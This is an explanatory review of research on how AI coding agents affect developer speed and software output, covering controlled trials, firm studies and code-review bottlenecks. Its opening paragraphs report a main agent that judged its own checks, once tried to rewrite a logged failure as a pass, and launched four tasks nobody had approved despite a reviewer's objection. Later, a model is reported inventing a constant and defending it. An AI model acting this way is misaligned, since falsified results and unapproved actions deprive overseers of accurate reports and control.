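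After each block of tasks, the workflow also checked whether any files had changed other than those the agent was allowed to change. The main agent flagged 11 of 247 checks. Six of those came from a cloud-storage program altering files in the background, and only one from the agent carrying out the tasks. But the main agent judged these checks itself, and it recorded some other undeclared changes as acceptable. Once it tried to rewrite a logged failure as a pass.

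Human approval didn't remove ambiguity either. In one project, the main agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The users replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved them, but the main agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. The users later had the figures restored.

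## Do programmers finish faster with AI in controlled trials?

Abenhaïm's agent changed a large codebase in three days, but nobody knows how long the same change would have taken by hand. Controlled trials provide a comparison by randomly assigning AI to some programmers or tasks and not others. A trial that times the whole job also counts work that users easily forget, such as writing the request, checking the output and repairing it.

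Some trials measure how long each task takes, and others count how many tasks people finish. The resulting percentages are easy to confuse. Someone who finishes 26% more tasks of the same size in a week spends about 21% less time on each.

### A web server and three companies

In 2023 Peng and colleagues had developers write a web server in JavaScript, some with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and some without. The Copilot users finished 55.8% faster, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on how agents change software engineering. The task was precisely specified. The developers could see the automatic tests their server had to pass, so they had little to decide about what to build.

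Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that a very basic web server is unlike most software work, and that models have probably seen many similar ones in training. They also cite two other trials with invented tasks. In one, AI cut the time by 21%, and in the other, developers with AI met the requirements at a 65% higher rate.

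Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with access to an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. The tasks were whatever the job required, so the result can't be tied to a single level of specification. The 26% is a rough figure. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites lower gains from Cui and colleagues, with weekly pull requests up 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

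Another weakness of counting tasks, as Becker and colleagues point out, is that a developer with AI may split the same work into more pull requests. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed the records of 718 firms and found that gains in coding only partly carried over into output.

### Sixteen maintainers and their own issues

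METR ran a trial that used real work but fixed the tasks in advance. Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues paid 16 open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. On average, the developers had five years of experience and 1,500 commits on their project. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed issues they wanted to resolve, broke up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then assigned each of the 246 issues to allow AI or not. Developers could use any AI tool or none on 136 issues, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported the hours they spent, including time on changes that reviewers requested.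 Because they listed the issues before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting up the work afterwards.

The issues took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

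The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could generally tell long issues from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. The plain averages differ by 34%, but the issues in the AI group happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate corrects for that. Because only 16 developers took part and the interval for the slowdown starts at 2%, the trial is stronger evidence against a 24% saving than for a slowdown of any particular size.

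### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Waiting took only 4% of their time and reviewing or cleaning up AI output took 9%, so neither explains the result alone.

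The researchers then examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on issues they were more familiar with.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in such places.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
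- The AI did not use the unwritten knowledge that the developers had of the project.

Becker and colleagues found evidence against six other possible causes, including cheating and the use of outdated models, and couldn't decide about the remaining nine. One of those nine is inexperience with Cursor. Developers who had used it before were slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody seemed to improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The researchers warn that they had too few issues to test the causes separately, so the causes they list are hypotheses that need further testing.

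The last cause on the list concerns specification. The issues ranged from brief descriptions of a problem to detailed analyses. A brief issue may tell someone who has maintained a project for five years everything they need, because they already know the conventions, the fragile parts and what a reviewer will reject. An AI model given the same text has to guess all of this. How well an issue specifies the work therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, and the maintainers had to either write down what they knew or correct the result.

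Becker and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on some of these projects, could often write the core of a change correctly, but typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Issue reports rarely include these requirements, although the projects' maintainers insist on them.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, mentions a smaller study with similar results, in which 19 participants brought their own tasks and AI resolved only about half of them.

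### A participant's account

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16, wrote about the trial on domenic.me. Denicola is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces most of a web browser in JavaScript and has just over a million lines of code. Much of the work is turning published web standards into code that passes a shared set of tests. Denicola calls these standards "basically computer code, written in a strange formal dialect of English", so they come close to the complete specification that some programmers say is all an agent needs.

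The models were surprisingly bad at following the standards. Denicola says this was because pasting a link to a standard didn't put the relevant passage into the model's input in a readable format, and because the models had older versions in their training data and tended to write from memory. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro insisted on adding a numeric constant for a new kind of style rule because older rules have one. The standard doesn't include that constant, so Gemini made up a value and defended the addition with a theory about a "combined, effective standard".

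Repetitive work went a little better. Denicola asked the agent for many similar tests, and it ignored the conventions in neighbouring files, such as linking to the issue each test covers. After Denicola refined the prompt several times, the agent wrote three or four good tests in a row, then went wrong again and needed a fresh session. Denicola had expected the job to take an hour, but it took 4 hours and 20 minutes. A performance problem took 4 hours and 7 minutes instead of the expected 30 minutes. Some estimates for the tasks without AI were also far off, in both directions, so Denicola trusts the average over all 246 issues more than any single comparison.

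Denicola attributes the gap between belief and measurement to the fun of working with the agent. Getting it to do everything became a kind of game, while the tasks without AI meant sitting down and typing. Work that feels easier can seem quicker.

Denicola would now write detailed issue descriptions with specific implementation suggestions, then give all nine AI tasks to separate agents at once. Denicola would lose little time if an agent got stuck for half an hour, because there would be another agent's work to review in the meantime. METR's trial did not test this way of working.

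### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading among open-source developers. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The design was the same, but the new projects were more varied, and some were smaller and younger.

With AI, the returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers in 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI helped. Still, the estimate for the returning developers has moved a long way from the 19% slowdown.

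Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld certain tasks. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline to take part.

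These gaps bias the result against AI. The tasks where developers expect the most help are missing from the data. Suppose AI saves 5% on the tasks a developer submits and 60% on the third of their work that they hold back. If all the tasks are about the same length, the true saving is about 23%, but the trial would measure only 5%. Developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, working without AI would look quicker than it was.

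The timing also became less reliable. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions.

METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the benefit, and that developers likely gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025. This argument assumes developers can tell in advance where AI will help, but in the first trial they were wrong about that on average.

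There is some evidence that developers had become better at judging when AI would save them time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalysed the published data and found an overall saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half the data was missing and resembled the high end of what remained, which gave a saving of 20%. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off and the other settings to favour large effects, and says that no calculation can really correct for tasks nobody observed. The developer with the 20-hour issues expected to save 90%, far more than anything in the data.

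METR listed several ways to redesign the trial, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from holding tasks back, but would lose the realism that made the first trial valuable. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would also prevent this, but even more people would refuse to join. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade them to join.

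### Agents compared with weaker tools

Other researchers have avoided the problem by giving everyone some AI. For *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues recruited 20 students who used Copilot regularly but had never used an agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks of the same kind. The tasks came from public benchmarks and included fixing a bug in an existing project, adding a feature to an existing project, and collecting and processing web data. The researchers picked tasks that agents had failed to solve alone.

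Students' solutions were on average 35% more correct with the agent, and the students spent about half as much of their own time. Much of that saving came from the agent's ability to set up environments and debug by itself. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The study also doesn't show how either tool compares with no AI. The agent in Appelt and Glauben's trial also saved time, but did not make the code significantly more correct.

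Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, also measured what people understood afterwards. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. The description listed five requirements, covering the order of turns, what a click does, when the game ends, the layout and the status message. Half the students had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that only explained syntax and gave generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026.

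The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. They then scored much lower than the chatbot group on 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained or what would change if a line were different. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but the chatbot group did better after the researchers adjusted for the agent group's more complete starting programs.

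The task description was a complete specification, and about 79% of the students' prompts to the agent were requirements copied from it. Students who at some point rephrased a requirement in code terms scored 74% on the questions, while those who copied scored 65%, although both groups had similar background knowledge. This evidence is weak because only nine students rephrased a requirement this way and the groups overlap, but it fits the idea that people learn about a program by deciding how it should work.

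Programmers in ordinary jobs don't get a list of requirements to paste. The students skipped the planning because the researchers had already done it, so their time savings are weak evidence of the total time needed for a task that starts with a vague request.

Anthropic ran a randomised trial to see whether AI help gets in the way of learning. The trade publication PPC Land reports that 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar Python library, some with AI and some without. Those with AI finished only marginally faster and averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, against 67% for the others. So the large time savings on small, self-contained tasks don't always appear.

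A programmer who doesn't understand the code might also leave code that is harder for others to change. Borg, Graham and Kini (2025) tested this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. Some added a feature to a Java web application with AI and some without, and then new developers extended their code. Those who received code written with AI were no slower than the others. This suggests that using AI harms the programmer's understanding but not necessarily the code.

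The most discouraging recent result comes from industrial robotics. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), the same developers worked with and without an agent on two separate days. The agent matched or beat working without AI on both days for only one task, generating matrices of robot trajectories. This task takes highly repetitive code, and the developers already knew the trajectories. The researchers had expected much better because a language model had managed key steps of the same tasks in their earlier, tidier tests. They attribute the shortfall to the messier setting and the developers' inexperience with agents. By the second day, the gap in code quality and readability had narrowed, but most of the gap in functionality remained.

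Newer trials may provide even less evidence about working without AI. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a randomised trial from September, gave all 16 participants the same coding agent and varied only the interface. Fifteen of them already used AI coding tools several times a day. In August, Stanford researchers registered a larger trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026).

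### METR's substitutes: transcripts and a survey

If people won't work without AI, researchers can instead estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session, ignored failed and abandoned work, and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed for the rest. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent, counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message.

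The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 for the seven people. METR regards them as soft upper bounds for three reasons. People use Claude Code where they expect it to work, so the transcripts leave out tasks where it would have failed. In a sample of eight pull requests by one person, three and a half were jobs the person would have skipped without AI. And staff usually work in areas they know, where they would be faster than the generic engineer whose time the model estimated.

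The estimates are rough. METR checked them against 34 human estimates and found them typically within a factor of two or three, and mostly too high. When several staff members estimated their own time savings over a few days, each gave a lower figure than the calculated one.

A large speedup on some tasks also gives a smaller speedup over the whole day. In METR's example, a researcher codes for four hours at four times the usual speed and spends four hours in meetings. That makes 20 hours of ordinary work in an eight-hour day, a speedup factor of 2.5. But this assumes there is a use for 16 hours' worth of code. If the researcher needs only the usual four hours' worth, the day's work takes five hours instead of eight, and the factor is 1.6.

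The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Much of the gain may come from running agents in parallel, which METR's trials would largely have missed because they treated issues one at a time. But the extra tasks people start in parallel may be worth less.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked about speed and value separately because the two can differ. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

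METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

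The respondents also estimated in retrospect that their gain in value in March 2025 was 1.3 times. The developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI that month. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results can be true, but the survey's respondents may be remembering a gain that didn't happen, as the trial's participants did.

### Why the results do not add up

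*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different ways of measuring productivity or something close to it. A typical study used five. Even the time to complete a task can be measured in seconds, as an estimated percentage or as a rating on a scale of agreement, so two studies of time can often be compared only on whether it went up or down.

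The way researchers measured productivity also affected what they found. The review collected 167 results from the studies that set out to measure productivity, and 63.5% of them were positive. The share was higher where researchers asked people for their impressions than where they measured something directly:

| Kind of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people perceived (90 results) | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
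| What researchers measured (77 results) | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |

Some of the difference comes from the questions. If a survey asks people whether they agree that "my productivity is improved", someone who became slower and someone who noticed no change would both disagree. The comparison is also less solid than the number of results suggests, because several results often came from the same study. But it does fit METR's trial, which measured both how fast people worked and how fast they thought they were.

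Of the 27 studies that set out to measure productivity, only 15 discussed other factors that might explain their results, and 21 of the 44 factors in the review come from METR's first trial. Developer experience, experience with AI tools, and the complexity of the task or project came up most often. Junior developers seem to gain more, and gains seem to shrink as tasks become more complex, but the findings for senior developers conflict.

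### Did the specification make the difference?

Sorting the main trials by how much the task description settled in advance gives a tempting pattern:

| Trial | Task description | Comparison | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | required behaviour, with visible tests | Copilot or no AI | developers | 55.8% faster |
| Balepur and colleagues | full list of requirements | agent or syntax-only chatbot | 54 students | faster and more accurate |
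| Chen and colleagues | benchmark tasks | agent or Copilot | 20 students | 35% more correct, half the user's time |
| METR, late 2025 | developers' own issues | AI or no AI | 57 developers | 18% or 4% less time, both uncertain |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | developers' own issues | AI or no AI | 16 maintainers | 19% more time |

The biggest gains come from the trials with the fullest descriptions. But those trials also gave people small, self-contained tasks or code they had never seen, while METR's developers worked on large projects they knew well. A maintainer's advantage over an AI model would shrink on unfamiliar code whatever the description said, so the table can't separate the effects of specification and familiarity. Two of the trials also had no group without AI.

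Two observations count against specification as the main explanation. The returning developers in METR's second trial described their issues much as before, yet the result went from a slowdown to a probable time saving, so better tools, practice or the choice of tasks must account for the change. Denicola had unusually complete specifications but got little from them because the models of early 2025 didn't follow them.

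None of these trials randomly varied how much detail programmers were given about the same task. The experiments that did vary the detail, such as *SWE-CHAIN* and LHAW, had agents working without people, so they measured success but not people's time. Agarwal and colleagues proposed a three-group experiment that would randomise who writes a specification and who shares it with the agent, but it would not show how much detail is worth the time it takes to write.

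## Does faster coding produce more finished software?

Trials measure how long people take on single tasks, and their results vary widely. A company cares more about how much finished software it ships, which also depends on the people who decide what to build, review the code, test it and release it. If those steps take as long as before, they limit the benefit of faster coding.

### The arithmetic of coding time

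If coding is a fraction *c* of the work and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *c* + *c*/*k*), according to the formula behind Brooks's argument. Even if coding were instantaneous, the factor would be at most 1/(1 − *c*).

The limit depends heavily on what counts as coding. Microsoft developers surveyed for *Time Warp* (2025) reported spending about 11% of their week on coding, 9% on debugging, 6% on architecture and design, 5% on code review, and 12% on meetings and other communication. The estimates collected in *Knowledge Activation* (2026) range from 11% to 16% for coding alone and exceed 60% when debugging and refactoring are included.

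Coding in the narrow sense takes 11% of a 40-hour week, or 4.4 hours. Without it, the same work would take 35.6 hours, so a developer could do about 12% more in a week. Eliminating debugging as well would raise that to 25%. Eliminating coding in the broad sense would free 24 of the 40 hours, so the developer could do two and a half times as much. These figures assume that the other work stays the same, but more code usually means more reviewing. If the two hours of weekly review doubled, eliminating coding in the narrow sense would let the developer do only about 6% more.

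Developers may also fill the time they save with more coding. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, classified 17 million tasks from the project trackers of 500 firms. Before AI, 54% of a worker's monthly tasks relied on coding and needed little knowledge of the company. After firms adopted interactive tools such as Copilot, that share rose by one percentage point. The result doesn't support the hope that engineers would move on to planning and strategy, though it doesn't cover autonomous agents.

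### What happened in 718 firms

In their larger study, Chen and Stratton, both at Harvard, measured what firms produced. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data covered about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in the project tracker Jira.

The firms adopted AI at different times, and the researchers used those differences to estimate its effect, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose two firms each open 100 pull requests a week. One adopts agents in June and reaches 130 by November, while the other has not yet adopted them and reaches 107. The estimated effect of AI is 23 extra pull requests a week rather than 30, because the first firm would probably have gained seven without it, as the second did.

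After adopting agents, firms added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting the Jira issues that firms resolved, which happens once the work is in use, and the epics they completed, which are whole projects or features. Both rose only slightly, and the increases could be due to chance. The estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Reviews also took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

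If coding takes up little of the week, faster coding should raise output only slightly. If 30% more code means that coding goes 1.3 times as fast, developers who spend 11% of their time coding would produce about 3% more, a gain this study could not distinguish from zero. Developers who spend 60% of their time coding would produce 16% more, which the estimates exclude unless extra reviewing used up some of the gain.

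The method assumes that, without AI, early and late adopters would have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that firms adopt at different times mostly because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some of them. But a firm that adopts agents early may also be reorganising its engineering teams, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Buying a tool doesn't mean that every engineer uses it, so the average effect on a firm understates the effect on heavy users.

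Issue counts would miss growth in output if each issue became larger. To check this, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. The check would probably miss improvements in quality, such as a more reliable version of the same feature. Firms also did not use the gains to make large staff cuts, since the estimates rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%.

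### From lines of code to releases

The losses between writing and shipping are easier to see among individual developers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year who seem not to use AI may use it privately. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

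| Stage of production | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

An interactive agent works while the developer watches and corrects it. Adding both autocomplete and autonomous agents brings the total to 2.8 times as many commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The paper's 20% and 30% figures for releases are consistent because only the 30% figure includes autocomplete.

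Some of this decline is weak evidence of bottlenecks. Agents write wordy code, which inflates line counts, although that can't explain why releases rise so much less than pull requests. The number of releases is also an odd measure of output, because a project that publishes a new version every month can double the features in each one without releasing more often.

The release estimate is also fragile. It excludes people who had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, who made up most of the sample, and it varies by tool. Claude Code users released 29% more, while the estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. All the figures come from public repositories, so they omit most company software.

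Developers are releasing many more apps, but people are not using new apps more. About 100,000 new apps appeared on Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or users have no attention to spare for them.

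### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output, which AI can multiply, and the human effort of turning that output into something larger. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one of these inputs can replace the other. At zero, a stage needs them in fixed proportions, just as extra wheels without extra frames produce no more bicycles. The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

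A worked example shows how restrictive that is. Let *A* be the AI-side output and *H* the human effort, both starting at 1, with equal weights. Final output is:

`Y = (0.5 × A^r + 0.5 × H^r)^(1/r)`, where `r = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity`

For an elasticity of 0.25, *r* is −3. Suppose *A* rises to 2.8, the measured increase in commits, and *H* stays at 1. Since 2.8 to the power −3 is about 0.046, the bracket contains 0.023 + 0.5 = 0.523. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so output rises by 24%. If *A* grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero, the bracket approaches 0.5, and output approaches 1.26, so no amount of AI output can raise the total by more than 26%.

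Other elasticities would give very different results:

| Elasticity | Output gain when *A* = 2.8 | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 700% |
| 1 | 67% | unlimited |

The 26% limit applies only while human effort stays fixed. If developers spend some of their saved time on review and raise *H* to 1.3, the gain at an elasticity of 0.25 rises from 24% to 59%. The formula predicts a smaller gain than the calculation with a share of coding time because that calculation assumes people can move their saved hours to whatever work remains.

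Equal weights are also only an illustration. Weights of 0.75 on the previous stage's output and 0.25 on human effort best fit the autocomplete results. With those weights, 2.8 times as many commits should produce 52% more pull requests, 29% more projects and 19% more releases, and even unlimited commits would yield only 20% more releases. The measured gain in releases is 30%, so probably either agents help directly with the later stages, as Demirer and colleagues conclude, or the true elasticity is higher. The 0.25 comes from fitting two numbers to five points, all from autocomplete, and the researchers call it suggestive.

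### More pull requests at Microsoft, more complexity in open source

Early in 2026 Microsoft let its engineers use two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, three Microsoft researchers estimate that early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). They predicted what the adopters would have merged without the agents from the output of engineers who never used either one, using a model fitted to 15 months of earlier data.

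The gain lasted through the four months of the study, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be chance. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. Heavier use may not have caused all of this increase, because people with many easy changes to make have more reason to open the agent.

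Adopters chose to use the tools, so they might have had a productive spring without them. To test for this, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect. That makes it less likely that an existing trend explains the result, but it doesn't rule out new projects that began in January. The researchers acknowledge that Microsoft sells such tools and that they did not measure quality. Their 24% is close to the 23% rise in pull requests that Chen and Stratton found, in firms where the number of resolved issues hardly changed.

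In open-source projects, the effect of coding agents on output depends on whether developers already used AI tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared projects that adopted autonomous agents with similar projects that didn't. In 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI use, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In 117 projects that already used AI editors, commits rose by 3% and lines added fell by 6%, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. The second group is small, and the true change in its commits could be anywhere from a 14% fall to a 23% rise.

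Static-analysis warnings, which automatically flag suspicious code, rose by about 18% in both groups, though the rise in the smaller group could be due to chance. Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. More complex code takes longer to review and change, so a project could gain speed at first and lose it later. However, code in projects with AI editors was already becoming more complex two months before the agents arrived, so agents may not have caused all of the increase.

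### Review as the bottleneck

Code review can become a bottleneck even though it takes only about 5% of a developer's week, because changes can pile up in a queue even when each one takes little time to review. For example, if a team can review 110 pull requests a week and agents raise the number it opens from 100 to 123, the team merges 110, a gain of 10%, and the backlog grows by 13 a week. After ten weeks, 130 pull requests are waiting, and each new one waits more than a week for review.

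The team could clear this queue by spending about 12% more time on review. If developers spend 5% of their time on review, as at Microsoft, that adds less than fifteen minutes per developer per week. If queues persist, it is probably because only a few people know the code well enough to review it, or because people would rather write code. Scientific American describes a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper that found AI can lead open-source developers to spend less time reviewing and managing issues and more time writing code.

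People who build with agents describe the same problem. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, wrote in April that her team's bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports that in 28 million automated build-and-test runs at the company CircleCI, activity on unfinished features rose sharply while the flow of changes into the main version of the code was flat or falling. Some projects limit the contributions they accept. The programmer Armin Ronacher gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people who aren't already trusted.

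Public GitHub data are less worrying. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to get any review, though the gap was narrowing. Agents' pull requests also had a shorter median time to merge in every month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds negligible differences in merge time and comments between agents' and people's pull requests.

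These findings are compatible with slower reviews inside companies. Many agent pull requests on GitHub probably belong to people who own the project and merge their own changes without waiting for a review, while companies more often require a colleague's approval. When reviewers do engage with AI code, it seems to take them more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI code than for human code.

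How long an agent's pull request waits also depends on the project. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, estimates that differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation, even after controlling for the agent and the change. In a project one standard deviation slower than average, agents' pull requests wait 2.8 times as long as in an average project, while people's wait 2.2 times as long. A better agent might therefore do little for a team whose review process is slow.

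### Would better specifications ease review?

A clear specification could help reviewers in two ways. The agent would get more right the first time, so reviewers would send back fewer changes. Reviewers could also compare the code with a stated intention rather than infer the intention from the code. No study has randomly varied the specification and measured the effect on reviewing, so the evidence is indirect.

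The available numbers suggest that precise specifications would have a modest benefit. If a firm opens 23% more pull requests and each needs 11.8% more rounds of review, its reviewers face about 38% more rounds. Specifications that eliminated the extra rounds per pull request would still leave a 23% increase. To lower it further, they would have to make agents' changes easier to review than human ones, or reduce the number of changes that shouldn't have been written. This calculation combines results from private firms and public projects, so it is only a rough guide.

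Agents describe their pull requests differently, and *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) reports that reviewer engagement and merge rates also differ by agent. This would fit the idea that a clearer statement of intent makes review easier, but the differences could also arise because people give different agents different tasks.

Microsoft's survey suggests that developers already use planning for this purpose. One respondent thought the tools suited senior developers best, because they can break work into small chunks for the AI to implement and then check each result. Another respondent, a senior engineer, reported that a coding assignment often took 5 to 10 clarifying prompts, each taking 10 to 15 minutes. A fuller specification might have saved much of that waiting, but the engineer spent the time reviewing other people's pull requests, so less time was lost than those figures suggest.

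Specifications also take time from the same experienced people who review code. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's study, points out that gathering requirements and making design decisions hold up many teams. Asking these teams for more detailed specifications could add to delays before coding while reducing delays after it.

### If agents took over review

In the formula, the output of a stage that needs no human effort grows by the same factor as the output of the stage before it. With reliable automatic review, 2.8 times as much code could therefore become 2.8 times as many approved changes, rather than 24% more. The limit would then be the next stage that needs people, such as testing with users, deciding what to release or persuading people to use the software.

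Agents already review a great deal of code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identifies 248,641 pull requests that an AI wrote and an AI reviewed. The author and reviewer were different products in about 45,000 of them, or 1.6% of all the agent-written pull requests in the data. The first review typically arrived within 1.2 minutes when the products differed and 4.7 minutes when they were the same. The wait for a first review is therefore short, but these times don't show whether the reviews were correct.

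An automatic reviewer also needs something to compare the code with. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* describes agents that check each change against the team's standards and the original plan before a person sees it. The specification would then be more valuable because it would guide both the code's author and its reviewer, but both would miss any mistake in it. A reviewing agent may also misread the specification in the same way as the coding agent, since models in the rate-limiter exercise often shared a misreading.

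Ronacher doubts that review can really be automated. O'Reilly reports that even an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic said in June 2026 that verification, review and security had replaced writing code as her team's bottlenecks.

### Are these only early effects?

Companies may not have adjusted to coding agents yet. The agents improved sharply in the winter of 2025–26, and Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases rose gradually after adoption, as they would if finished software lags behind code. Jellyfish also says that many firms use AI for low-risk work such as fixing old bugs, which would hide any effect on major features.

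AI in manufacturing has followed a similar path. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used US Census data for 2017 and 2021 and found that it lowered productivity at first and raised it later, with the largest early losses at older businesses. The comparison with coding agents is loose, because factories had to invest in robots and carry more unfinished stock, while a software firm can start using agents within days. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and describe AI adoption as widespread but shallow. They think delayed revenue probably explains why productivity gains are hard to see.

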